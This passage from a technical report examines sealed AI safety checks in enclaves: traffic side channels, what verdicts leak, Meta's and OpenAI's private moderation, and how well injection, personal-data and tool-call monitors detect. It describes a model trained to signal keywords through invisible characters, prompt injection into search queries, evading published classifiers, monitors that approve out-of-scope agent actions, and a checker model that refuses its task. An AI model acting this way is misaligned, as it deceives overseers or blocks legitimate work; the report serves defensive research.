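Streaming reveals more, because many services send each token as soon as the model produces it. In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Roy Weiss and colleagues showed that the sizes of the encrypted packets then reveal the length of every token. They trained a language model to guess sentences from these lengths. It accurately reconstructed 29% of an AI assistant's responses and identified the topic of 55%. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers used packet sizes and timing to recognise conversations about a chosen sensitive topic, almost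 perfectly for many of the 28 models they tested. Both attacks were on ordinary encrypted services, but an enclave that streams its answers this way would have the same problem.

A dishonest operator could also make the leak worse on purpose. Hess and colleagues describe a model trained to add invisible characters to its answer whenever a message contains certain keywords. Anyone watching the network could then pick out those users by the length of the encrypted response. A guardrail model could send signals in the same way.

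#### Padding and its costs

Padding adds meaningless data so that messages of different lengths look alike. Hess and colleagues recommend a scheme called Padmé, which rounds lengths up in steps that grow with the message. Between 1,024 and 2,047 bytes the step is 64 bytes, so every response from 1,281 to 1,344 bytes is padded to 1,344 bytes. At this size the padding adds at most about 6%. An observer still learns the approximate length, which would be enough to distinguish the two price lists.

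Hiding the length completely requires much more padding, because every answer must be as long as the longest one permitted. If that limit were 16,000 bytes, a 400-byte answer would have to grow fortyfold. Padding also doesn't hide the timing of the stream. To hide that, the enclave has to release the answer in batches or hold it until it is complete, so the user waits longer for the first words.

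Meta left the length of WhatsApp's responses unmasked, arguing that an attacker would need a sophisticated method to learn only a little about users it couldn't identify. That argument is reasonable for WhatsApp, where the relay hides who sent each request. The same leak matters more at a company gateway, whose operator knows which customer sent each request. Padding the traffic wouldn't hide the length from the operator as long as the enclave reports token counts for billing.

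#### A verdict that shows in the timing

The same signals could reveal what a sealed check decided. If the enclave blocks the quotation request before it reaches the model, the host sees no connection to the provider and a short, fixed reply after perhaps 50 milliseconds, whereas an ordinary answer would stream for several seconds. The host can then conclude, without decrypting anything, that the check blocked the request. This is an inference from the leakage that Xie and colleagues list. They could not measure it because AEGIS runs no checks.

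To hide that it blocked a request, the enclave could delay the refusal for as long as a normal answer takes and pad it to a normal length. It would also have to send the provider a harmless dummy request of similar size, which would add token charges.

### What to verify before sending text

The journal app described in *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) follows much of the auditors' advice. Before it sends text or even a password to its enclave on Microsoft's cloud, it verifies evidence from the main processor, the start-up software and the GPU, and it sends nothing if any check fails. It takes the firmware's patch level from the chip's certificate. The expected values are part of the app's open-source code, so the company can't change them without visibly issuing a new version to everyone.

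For an enclave that inspects an agent's requests, the client should confirm that:

- the signatures lead back to the makers of both the processor and any GPU that will read the text, with debugging and bypass modes off;
- AMD's or Intel's own certificate, and not only the attestation, shows an up-to-date patch level;
- the attestation contains the client's fresh random number and is tied to this connection;
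- the chip is on a published list of the operator's machines and isn't one whose key has leaked;
- the measurement belongs to a recent version that somebody has reviewed and rebuilt from source, and covers every setting that could change what the program does;
- the guardrail model and its rules are the ones the customer expects;
- the enclave can send text only to destinations that the customer has approved, and the key for encrypting the answer travels inside the encrypted request.

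Most of these checks can run automatically in a fraction of a second, but reviewing the code takes people or capable coding agents much longer and must be repeated for every release. The client still can't detect a device in a memory slot, and tying the attestation to the connection may not stop the redirection that Sardar's group found. So a firm with very sensitive text should also ask who owns the building that houses the inspector's machines, and prefer an inspector that rents them from a company with no interest in the firm's prices.

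## What a check may report outside the protected boundary

A security check has to produce some output to be useful, even if it runs in a flawless enclave. At the least, the sales employee's agent has to learn whether it may send the quotation. Operators usually want more, such as the category of a violation, a daily count of blocked requests, an alert for the security team or a signed receipt showing that the check ran. All these outputs depend on the plaintext, so anyone who receives one learns something about the request. Padding and delays hide the size and timing of the traffic but don't prevent this disclosure.

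Knodel and colleagues would keep all of a check's output from the provider of an end-to-end encrypted service, because their definition protects anything calculated from a message. Most firms haven't promised their staff that much protection. These firms need to know how much the output can reveal and who decides what it reveals.

### How much a verdict can carry

The information a check's result reveals about a request can be measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a check can return K different results, each result reveals at most log₂ K bits about the request on average, however the check works internally.

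| What the check reports | Possible results | Most it can carry per request |
|---|---|---|
| Allow or block | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of 16 categories | 16 | 4 bits |
| Yes or no for each of 16 categories | 65,536 | 16 bits |
| Yes or no for each of 1,000 rules | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1,000 bits |

At 8 bits per character, 1,000 bits could hold 125 characters of text, which is enough for the customer's name, the product and the price.

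Most real verdicts carry far less information than the maximum. If a check blocks a share p of all requests, its verdict carries −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average. For one block in 1,000 requests, that is about 0.011 bits. But this average hides a difference between requests, because the operator learns almost nothing about each of the 999 allowed requests and a good deal about the blocked one.

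The number of bits a check reports is also a poor measure of harm, because whoever writes the rules chooses what those bits reveal. A rule could flag any request that contains a particular customer's name, the code name of a merger or the name of a journalist. That single bit may be all the operator wanted to know.

With a few more questions, the operator could recover an exact value. Suppose it knows that the firm's internal price is a whole number of euros below 16,384. Since 2¹⁴ = 16,384, fourteen yes-or-no answers are enough. The operator begins with a rule that blocks any price of at least €8,192, then tries €12,288, then €14,336. The answers are yes, yes and no, so the price lies between €12,288 and €14,335. Each further answer halves the range until only €14,200 is left. The operator could change one rule between requests, because the agent resends its history, including the price,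 at every step. It could also load fourteen rules at once and get the price from a single request.

This attack requires no break-in or hardware fault. If the enclave loads its rules as data, the operator can change them without changing the program's measurement. A trained classifier can hide what the check looks for even better. Its developer could train it to flag one person's name along with recipes for weapons, and a hash of its weights would prove only that nobody had changed the model since.

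Receipts have a similar weakness if they contain a plain hash of the text, as the guardrail proofs of Jin and colleagues did. Someone who knew everything in the quotation except the price could use an ordinary computer to hash all 16,384 possible versions and find the match in well under a second. To prevent this, the user's software can add a long, secret random number to the text before hashing it.

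### Limiting what comes out

If a check reports n results about the same text, each with K possible values, the results can carry at most n × log₂ K bits in total. A designer can lower this limit by using a few broad categories and by restricting how many results leave the enclave, counting every repeated check of the same history. Even with both measures, an operator allowed only one bit could use it to report whether the text contains a particular journalist's name. To prevent this, the check's rules have to be public, the same for everyone and fixed before the request arrives.

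An operator that only wants to know whether its check works can collect totals instead of individual verdicts. But exact totals can still reveal an individual verdict. If a firm's check reports that it blocked 412 emails in a day, someone who knows the verdict on every email except one sales employee's, and counts 411 blocked, can work out that the employee's email was blocked too.

Differential privacy is the standard protection against this. The system adds random noise to the total so that no single person's data has much effect on the result. Formally, let D and D′ be two sets of data that differ only in one person's contribution, and let M be the procedure that produces the noisy total. For every set S of possible results, the procedure must satisfy

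P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. If each person adds at most one to the count and ε is 0.5, a common choice of noise changes the total by about 2 on average. The firm might see 410 or 415 instead of 412, which is accurate enough for judging a check. No result would be more than e<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 1.65, times as likely with the employee's email as without it. Each further report about the same emails weakens this protection. After ten reports, ε adds up to 5 and the factor grows to about 148, so the operator also has to limit the number of reports.

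#### Scam Alert as an example

Meta's Scam Alert feature for WhatsApp follows nearly all of these rules. Once a user turns it on, a small model on the phone checks messages from people outside the user's contacts for signs of a scam. Only the user sees the warning. They can then block the sender, report the message or mark the chat as trusted, but the message isn't reported automatically.

Meta publishes the model's weights so that researchers can test whether it detects anything besides scams. Every version, including experimental ones, goes into a public log before any phone can load it. Each phone randomly selects its own experimental group, so Meta can't send a special model to one person.

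Meta still wants to know how often the warnings appear and whether users believe them. Each phone counts its warnings and the user's responses, then sends the counts to an enclave at a random time through a relay that hides the phone's network address. The enclave combines counts from many phones, discards any result with too few contributors and adds noise. It also limits how many totals it releases and when. If the privacy settings are weaker than the limits built into the app, the phone sends nothing.

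Publishing the weights lets a scammer try different wordings against the model until one passes. A provider also can't identify an attacker from totals alone. This limit is acceptable for a warning meant to help its recipient, but a provider that wants to suspend dangerous accounts needs a report about each account.

### Incognito Chat and the verdict that stays inside

On 13 May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, which lets people talk to its assistant, Meta AI, without Meta being able to read the conversation. It runs on Private Processing, the enclave system that the two security companies audited for WhatsApp. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) describes Incognito Chat as a text-only service that does not keep the conversation after the user leaves it.

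They explain that moderation happens in two ways, both inside the enclave. The language model has learned to refuse certain requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. Separate classifiers check prompts and responses and can also trigger a refusal. The user's phone receives an encrypted refusal, and Meta's ordinary systems never get the prompt, the classifier's judgement or the answer. For suicide and self-harm, such models generally direct the user to expert help instead of simply refusing. A person at Meta can read a conversation only if the user reports it.

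Christakis and Swire name three safety tools: Llama Guard 2, Llama Code Shield and CyberSec Eval 2. Their source is an older Meta post about Llama 3, although they say that Incognito Chat runs a newer model, Muse Spark. CyberSec Eval 2 is a set of tests for measuring a model's behaviour, so it is unlikely to be used to filter live conversations. Meta's own technical account, *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), mentions none of the three, even in the version updated in October 2026. It confirms that models in the system may classify their inputs, and that Meta designed the connections to hide anything that could reveal the result to the company, including the size of the traffic.

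Outsiders can't find out what these classifiers look for. Meta records hashes of its models, system prompts, "integrity" thresholds and a related database in the outside log kept by Cloudflare, but it keeps the models and prompts private. Users can export a report containing the hashes and could compare them to see whether everyone gets the same classifiers, but the hashes wouldn't show whether a classifier flags a politician's name. This secrecy would matter much more if Meta received the verdicts, since without them it can learn little about users from a hidden classifier, but it still matters to users whose requests are refused without explanation.

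The enclave also can't keep a record of offenders. Christakis and Swire say that a user who keeps trying to get around the safeguards is temporarily blocked, and that the enclave could do this by itself. But according to Meta, the enclave keeps nothing between requests, and the phone resends the conversation each time. The enclave could therefore count attempts within one chat, but the count would probably restart if the user opened a new one.

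#### Searches, logs and counters

Meta's enclave also outputs web search queries, which can reveal much more than a verdict. When a question needs recent information, a model in the enclave writes a search query from the prompt and the conversation. The query goes to Meta in plaintext, and Meta passes it to a search company. Each prompt can produce up to five queries of up to 100 characters each. If a query could contain any of the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard, five full-length queries could carry about 3,300 bits, more than three times as much as 1,000 yes-or-no rules.

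Meta doesn't attach the user's identity to these searches, and users can see each query and turn searching off. Leaving out the identity protects someone asking for a football score better than it would protect the sales employee, because a query about a discount for a named customer would identify the firm by itself.

The white paper is also inconsistent about whether prompt injection could expose private data. Its table of threats says that it can't, because features built on Private Processing share no data with anyone else. But in the section on web search, Meta says that it limits the number of queries partly because of the risk of prompt injection. The second statement is more realistic, because an attacker could hide an instruction in a message to try to get the model to put private details into a query.

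Logs leave the enclave only if they match patterns that Meta has approved in advance, and those patterns are part of the measured program. Meta exports all of a service's numerical counters without further filtering inside the enclave because it considers them free of user data, although the people responsible for each service review them. A request counter should be free of user data, but a refusal counter would be riskier, because anyone who read it every second on a quiet machine would see each refusal as it happened. The white paper doesn't list the service counters, so a refusal counter may not exist. It also doesn't mention adding noise or setting a minimum group size, both of which Meta does for Scam Alert.

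Anonymous routing makes such a leak less serious, since Meta wouldn't know whose request had raised the count. But under the October version of the white paper, some features can connect the phone directly to an enclave that Meta's gateway has selected, which may reveal the user's network address to Meta.

### What OpenAI learns from Private Safety Processing

OpenAI wants some of the information that Incognito Chat withholds from Meta. It described an early version of its plans in *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), published while it was resisting a demand for 20 million ChatGPT conversations. The company promised to develop client-side encryption that would make ChatGPT messages unreadable even to OpenAI, and fully automated systems to detect safety problems. Only serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, plans to harm others or cybersecurity threats,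 might reach a small team of vetted reviewers.

Those promises are hard to combine. If a reviewer can read an escalated conversation, some program must be able to release its text or key. The post doesn't explain what would prevent that program from releasing other conversations.

Axios reports that Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI previewed in August 2026, covers eligible businesses and users of OpenAI's API, but not people with consumer ChatGPT plans. It checks for patterns across related interactions, such as repeated attempts to get past a safeguard, several accounts working together, or an agent that continues after its user tells it to stop. The customer receives the full alert, but OpenAI receives only its category and severity.

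OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September. No such paper appears to have followed by early December, and the most detailed public account is a guide for developers. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a post by an AI consultancy, summarises that guide and says that the rollout began in phases on 22 September. The system works roughly like this:

1. A safety classifier refers an interaction for further examination, or a sampling policy selects it.
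2. OpenAI's system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage.
3. The record stays there for 30 days. The customer has to make sure that its own settings don't delete it sooner.
4. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location, but no copy. If the customer manages its own keys, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt the record.
5. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. If they find a risk, OpenAI gets the category and severity and decides whether to act against the account.
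6. The customer investigates with the text in its own storage. It can send some of that text to OpenAI if it wants to appeal.

Because the first step uses sampling, the customer may also store harmless conversations. OpenAI was also developing an option to keep the records on its own servers, encrypted with keys the customer controls.

The public descriptions leave out where the software reads the text while it looks for patterns. It must either decrypt the records or work from notes made while the text was readable. Customers could check which program was doing this if it ran in an attested enclave, but on an ordinary server they would have to trust OpenAI's promise that its staff don't look. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that enclaves and attestation can support safety checks without routine human access, and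 lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties. The talk shows what the company's engineers are considering, but it doesn't establish that Private Safety Processing already runs this way. As The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out in August, nobody outside the company could verify the central claim until OpenAI published the technical details.

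#### A small alert about a known customer

If OpenAI uses eight categories and four levels of severity, there are 33 possible results, including "no alert", so each report could carry about 5 bits. The real numbers may be different. The calculation also leaves out the identity of the customer an alert concerns, which OpenAI must know to suspend the account.

An alert can be revealing even when it includes none of the text. Suppose a company discovers a break-in and its engineers spend a night asking a model about the attacker's methods. OpenAI could learn from a severe cybersecurity alert that something was wrong several days before the company told its customers, and might easily guess what had happened.

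The index also reveals at least that records exist for a customer. If it contains times or account numbers, it would also show when the classifier flagged activity and whose activity it was. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade press article, quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who says that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining something. In Gogia's description, OpenAI wants the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert, whereas Anthropic, with its 30-day retention rule, wanted enough of the content to investigate the case itself.

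| | Scam Alert | Incognito Chat | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the check reads the text | The user's phone | Enclaves in Meta's data centres | OpenAI hasn't made this clear |
| What the company learns | Noisy totals for many users | No verdicts, by design | The category and severity of an alert about a known customer |
| What outsiders can see of the rules | The model's weights | Hashes only | No exact criteria at the time of the preview |
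| Stored text | None for the check beyond the user's own messages | None in the enclave after the request | Encrypted records in the customer's storage for 30 days |
| How the company's staff can see text | The user reports or shares it | The user reports it | The customer shares it, or a system flags an image as possible child sexual abuse material |

Unlike Incognito Chat, Private Safety Processing can detect an attack spread over a week of separate conversations. This requires keeping a memory of past requests and sending OpenAI repeated alerts about identifiable customers. If the alerts used broad, public categories and had a published limit on their number, those customers would be able to work out the most that OpenAI could learn.

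### The exception for suspected child abuse images

Private Safety Processing has an exception for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI explains in a footnote to its announcement that the law requires it to report apparent material of this kind. It therefore keeps any image its systems flag and has people review it, even if the customer has zero data retention. OpenAI already did this before announcing the new system.

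A check for child abuse images reports the whole image when it flags one, so a classifier's one-bit decision can release the 8 million bits in a one-megabyte photograph. If the classifier wrongly flags a photograph that a parent took for a doctor, a stranger will look at it. The usual defence is that a person should check the image before anyone makes such a serious accusation, and that the victims in real images have a strong claim to protection. Both points are persuasive, but they support an exception only for child abuse images. The same mechanism could release any other kind of image if somebody changed the classifier, so customers need to know that the rules are fixed for this check more than for any other.

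Incognito Chat avoids the problem for now because it doesn't accept images.

### Threats to life and referral to the police

A chatbot's refusal to help with a crime doesn't stop the person from committing it. If someone describes a plan to kill a named person, the enclave can refuse to assist and suggest a crisis line, but nobody else will know about the plan. Many people would expect a company that detected such a plan to call the police.

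Recent cases have strengthened this expectation. Christakis and Swire mention two from 2026, one in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February and one in Strasbourg in April, in which chatbot conversations became evidence in investigations of violent threats. OpenAI has referred some users to the police, but controversially failed to do so in the Tumbler Ridge case. Police forces and child-safety groups will probably argue that a sealed chatbot makes such referrals impossible. They can add that a messaging service only carries what people write to each other, whereas a chatbot provider's own product writes half of the conversation, and in a sealed system the provider can't inspect what its product has written.

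The opposing argument is that requiring providers to keep conversations readable is disproportionate, because nearly all of those conversations belong to people of no interest to the police. Investigators can often get location records, data from the suspect's devices and cloud backups instead. Swire and two co-authors have argued for years that police have more evidence available than ever, despite encryption. Access created for one government might also be used by other governments or by thieves. Christakis and Swire regard the basic question as the same one people have argued over since the 1990s, in a new setting.

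Meta has not been consistent on privacy. On 8 May, five days before it announced Incognito Chat, it ended optional end-to-end encryption for private messages on Instagram. Meta said few people had used it, but some observers suspected pressure from the police and child-safety groups.

As a compromise, the enclave could release a conversation only when it detects a serious threat to life. It would have to release the person's name and enough of the text for the police to judge whether the threat was real or part of a novel, because a category and severity alone wouldn't help them much. Whoever controls the trigger could then obtain any conversation by writing a rule that matches it. BlindBox had the same weakness in the mode where a single keyword match revealed the key to the whole connection.

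An automatic trigger for releasing information outside the protected boundary would be safer if its criteria were public and the same for everyone, and if a log recorded every release. The system could also limit the number of releases and tell users afterwards, unless telling them would endanger someone. This would not satisfy people who object to any automatic release, and a government could still demand new criteria later. But people would be able to see that change, which they can't do when a company's reviewers work under private rules.

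The decision falls partly on OpenAI's business customers, who receive the full alert, hold the records and can call the police themselves. That could work well for a hospital whose staff already handle such emergencies, but a small software company may have nobody reading its alerts overnight.

### Whether a provider can escape liability by not knowing

Much of the recent litigation against chatbot companies depends on what the companies knew. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, which families filed against OpenAI in California in April 2026, allege that the company knew or should have known about the danger and failed to act. Lawsuits over the suicides of young users make similar arguments. Christakis and Swire point out that the more carefully a company monitors conversations, the more evidence it creates for a future plaintiff or prosecutor.

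A sealed system largely removes that evidence. If Incognito Chat works as Meta describes it, Meta will have no record of what anyone discussed, and it will be hard to prove in court that the company knew. Christakis and Swire call this "no knowledge, no liability". They expect transparency reports to show fewer referrals, and outsiders would have to review a company's referral criteria without seeing the conversations. A company could choose encryption partly to avoid responsibility while still profiting from the product.

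One good reply is that a company that can't read conversations also can't misuse or lose them, which benefits most users whatever the company's motives. Another is that not knowing is an incomplete defence, because plaintiffs can still argue that the company should have known its product was dangerous and designed it differently. Christakis and Swire therefore expect accountability to move to the design stage, when the company chooses what its classifiers detect and when they intervene.

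Someone outside the company would have to examine those choices. The public can't easily do this because Meta keeps its classifiers private, but the hashes in Cloudflare's log could help in court. A judge could order Meta to hand over the model and thresholds it used on a particular day, and an expert could confirm that they matched the log. The expert could then test whether the classifier would have recognised the kind of conversation at issue, without reading anyone else's conversations.

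OpenAI may be more exposed to liability. If Private Safety Processing reported a severe threat of violence and OpenAI did nothing, a plaintiff could argue that the company had received a warning. OpenAI could answer that it had only a label and could not read the conversation. A court might accept that, or it might ask why OpenAI built a system that could report a threat without giving staff a way to find out what the threat was.

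## Whether sealed checks detect as well as open ones

Sealing a check could weaken it in two ways. The same detector might produce different results inside the protected boundary, or an operator might have to use a worse detector there.

Sealing a check should rarely change its verdict. An enclave runs the same program on the same text, so a guardrail should return the same verdict there as on an ordinary server, apart from tiny rounding differences between processors. Encryption also changed almost no verdicts in SealCall, the encrypted scoring system from Luo and colleagues, or in the guardrails that Min and colleagues tested.

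The more realistic worry is that a sealed check will detect worse than an open one. An enclave may be too small to run a large model, the check may not receive enough context, and an operator that can't read traffic may be slow to correct mistakes. Encrypted computation is also limited because only simple scoring methods run quickly on ciphertext. How much these limits matter depends on what the check is looking for.

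### Injections and personal data

Many injection detectors are small enough to run almost anywhere, so using an enclave barely limits the choice of detector. Their error rates are high even outside an enclave. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested four published detectors on 3,918 prompts, about half of them attacks, and also on 1,472 harmless prompts that discuss security or resemble instructions.

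| Detector | Injections caught | Confusing harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 37% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 42% | 18% |
| ProtectAI's detector | 86% | 22% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94% | 80% |

Shire and Kim deliberately chose difficult harmless prompts, so a firm would see fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic. They also trained their own detectors. The best had an F1 score of 0.988 on the main test, where it blocked only 1.2% of harmless prompts, but it blocked 31% of the security-related prompts from public collections. At any threshold that kept the F1 score above 0.95, it still blocked at least 23% of those prompts on average.

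Even the attack figures may be too optimistic. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites research finding that standard test sets overstate accuracy and that several production detectors fail on indirect attacks, where the instruction is hidden in a document. An agent that reads customers' emails is exposed to such attacks.

For sensitive data, the results depend heavily on the scoring method. Presidio, the general tool that missed only 4% of the personal details in the Enron emails, had the best F1 score of any system in *PIIBench* (2026), but it was just 0.14. PIIBench combines many datasets and counts a detection as correct only if the item's start, end and type all match exactly.

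*Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) describes a Cisco detector with 141 million parameters and compares it with three models of 307 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Hsu and Berlin set every detector's threshold using 100,000 real conversations from a public collection. Cisco's detector found the largest share of personal details in 9 of 14 comparisons under the benchmarks' original labels and in 11 under Cisco's own, and it needed 94% to 97% less GPU memory than the other models. When Hsu and Berlin trained a model of 307 million parameters the same way, the share of personal details it found was less than one percentage point higher. Cisco was testing its own product, but the results suggest that running in a small enclave doesn't greatly limit the detection of personal details.

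Small models detect some kinds of data less well than others. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) reports that its models, which have 145 to 209 million parameters, did best on items with a regular form, such as email addresses and phone numbers. A model trained specially for the task did better on names and usernames, which depend on context. None of Cisco's 12 categories would cover the sales firm's internal price of €14,200, so the firm would still have to list its prices itself.

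### Tool calls and unstated permissions

Size and context matter more for tool calls. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran three coding agents on 128 software tasks, such as deleting old files and restarting services. They recorded what each product's automatic checker did when the agent tried to change something outside the task's permitted scope, such as by deleting a colleague's files.

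| Product | Checker's model | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | Qwen 3.7 Max | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of these checkers is sealed, yet they showed no statistically significant ability to tell the two kinds of action apart. Stronger models from the same vendors didn't help, and Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more with them. Claude Opus 5.5 missed only one action, but that was because it refused to answer whenever the checker asked it to reason about a call, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

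The main cause was missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the earlier tool outputs. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could change, such as only files belonging to a particular user. With that sentence, the checkers approved 8% to 26% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked fewer permitted ones. The researchers took the added sentences from the answers they used for grading, so a firm's own wording might help less.

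In a further test with nine models, showing the checker the tool outputs helped only when it also had the rule. The models missed 9% of out-of-scope actions with the rule alone and 2% with both.

A checker must also be able to apply a rule once it has one. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested whether guardrails respect a user's authorisation. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters got both cases right in 4 of 24 pairs, while one with 27 billion did so in 23. Luo and colleagues tested much smaller classifiers, including SealCall, on 80 sets of changed permissions, and the classifiers failed on all of them.

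Training can make up for size when the danger is easier to recognise. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to judge tool calls. It averaged 84.8% accuracy on two sets of test calls, against 82.9% for a general model with 397 billion parameters. Luo and colleagues later ran a compressed version of StepGuard on 416 of their own cases, and it had an F1 score of 0.882, against 0.837 for SealCall. The difference roughly measures how much detection performance a firm loses by condensing a request into a few hundred numbers for encryption, although StepGuard may have seen some of the public cases in training.

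Results are worse in less familiar settings. In *OSGuard* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer through its screen, a specialised guardrail caught 21% of unsafe actions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 48%. *ToolSafe* reports that many guardrails also start flagging harmless calls once an injection appears anywhere in the history.

An enclave can receive all the context that an open check receives. A firm might give it more, such as a full list of confidential files and who may see them, because no outsider would read the list.

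### Which detectors fit

The enclave in the AEGIS gateway tests had 3 GiB of memory. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of these models would need:

| Detector | Parameters | Memory for weights | Where it could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 86 million | 0.2 GB | A small enclave |
| Cisco's personal-data detector | 141 million | 0.3 GB | A small enclave |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 1 billion | 2 GB | A small enclave, with little room to spare |
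| StepGuard | 4 billion | 8 GB | A larger enclave on an ordinary processor |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 8 billion | 16 GB | A protected GPU, for reasonable speed |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | A protected GPU |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 794 GB | About ten protected GPUs |

*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google has run a model with 4 billion parameters in enclaves on ordinary AMD processors and was adding protected GPUs for models above 20 billion. But Google's model can run slowly because it analyses stored data, whereas an agent has to wait for a tool-call check to finish. A firm whose agents had long histories would probably want a GPU for StepGuard too.

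Checks for injection and personal data are nearly as accurate inside the enclave as outside it. To judge permission, the firm has to pay for a protected GPU or accept a much weaker check.

### When attacks are rare

Error rates that look tolerable in a benchmark can be unworkable in practice. In SealCall's test data, 43% of the calls were unsafe. At a threshold meant to limit false alarms, SealCall caught 82.3% of them and wrongly flagged 15.3% of the safe calls. Suppose instead that a firm's agents make 100,000 calls, of which 100 are unsafe:

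- SealCall catches 0.823 × 100, or about 82 unsafe calls, and misses 18.
- It blocks 0.153 × 99,900, or about 15,285 safe calls.

Only one alert in 187 is a real attack. At one minute each, reviewing the alerts would take about 32 eight-hour days. For half the alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08% without SealCall missing any more attacks. The sales firm would do worse than these averages suggest, because SealCall wrongly flagged 26% of the safe calls that send something.

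Anthropic reports far fewer false alarms for Claude Code, whose classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. With its 17% miss rate, the classifier would raise 83 real alerts and about 400 false ones in the same 100,000 calls, so about one alert in six would be real. The comparison is loose because the miss rate comes from only 52 actions and because Yang and colleagues found much higher error rates on their tasks.

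Anthropic gets its low false-alarm rate by checking calls twice. A quick filter flags 8.5% of harmless calls, and the same model then reasons about the calls it flagged. The second check removes most of the false alarms but raises the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. An enclave with a protected GPU could run both checks, but running the second on encrypted data would take far too long.

In an open system, the inspector's analysts can read the flagged text when they handle the remaining alerts. SealCall's auditor holds only ciphertext and doesn't learn the verdict, so the alerts go to the customer, who may have no security staff.

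When Claude Code's classifier blocks a call, it returns the reason to the agent, which looks for another way to do the task. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At SealCall's false positive rate, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach 20 blocks after about 130 calls.

Users aren't reliable reviewers either. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one of their permission prompts with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts rejected it about 5% of the time. The testers had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, which may have made them careless, but anyone who gets thousands of false alarms would learn to click "approve".

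### Improving a detector without reading traffic

An operator that reads traffic can collect the attacks its detector missed and the harmless requests the detector blocked. Without access to the traffic, the operator needs other sources for both.

Christakis and Swire expect Meta to rely partly on users who choose to report a conversation. Reports should be good at revealing false alarms, because people notice when their requests are refused. They are much worse at revealing missed attacks. The sales employee may never learn that an email went to a hidden recipient, and a user who has tricked a model into giving dangerous instructions won't report it. An operator that tuned its detector using only reports would probably make it too lenient.

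Synthetic attacks can fill much of that gap. Zheng and colleagues used them because real unsafe actions are rare. Their software writes a task history that leads up to a risky step, then writes several continuations in which the agent takes the unsafe action, declines it, or finds a safe alternative. It also writes harmless tasks that use the same tools, so that the model can't learn to flag actions by the tool's name alone.

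Anthropic hired the safety company Apollo Research to insert synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, then strengthened its classifier against the ones that worked. Among other attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new classifier caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

Synthetic harmless text is less useful. Shire and Kim added invented harmless prompts to their detectors' training. This almost eliminated false alarms on similar invented prompts, but most false alarms on prompts written by real people remained. They did not test whether training on real prompts of the same kind would fix this. Public collections of real conversations could supply some of these prompts, as they did for Cisco's thresholds, but they contain few company emails. Customers can also volunteer their data. Anthropic's analysis of harmful actions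 in real sessions used only accounts that had agreed to it.

#### Noisy totals from an enclave

Google has deployed a way to study private data without anyone reading it. In the system that Cheu and colleagues describe, the analysis works like this:

1. A phone encrypts the data and attaches a policy listing the programs that may process it. It uploads nothing unless the policy is in a public log.
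2. A key service, which itself runs in an enclave, gives decryption keys only to the programs on that list.
3. A language model in an enclave reads each upload separately and assigns it to a category. The system then clears the model's memory.
4. Another program counts the categories and adds noise for differential privacy. Only the noisy totals leave the enclave.

Google used this to learn which topics people record with its Recorder app. The guarantee covers a single upload, so protection is weaker for people who upload often. The system also doesn't yet hide clues such as timing and the length of encrypted data.

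*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that groups similar chatbot conversations and summarizes each group, with differential privacy throughout. Google's researchers have since used it to study what people ask the company's image generator to make. They couldn't view the conversations or images themselves, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026).

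Google built these tools to understand how people use its products, but a security team could adapt them. An enclave could run an old detector and a new one on the same traffic and release a noisy count of how often they disagree, or of how often users override a block. If a new rule started blocking 3,000 ordinary emails a day, the increase would be obvious despite the noise.

Noisy totals would not reveal a new attack that somebody tries only once, because differential privacy hides the effect of any single upload. The totals also count only what a detector flags, so they can't reveal an attack that every detector in the enclave misses. They are therefore a good replacement for reading traffic when the problem is false alarms, but a poor one for finding unfamiliar attacks.

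### Public rules and secret rules

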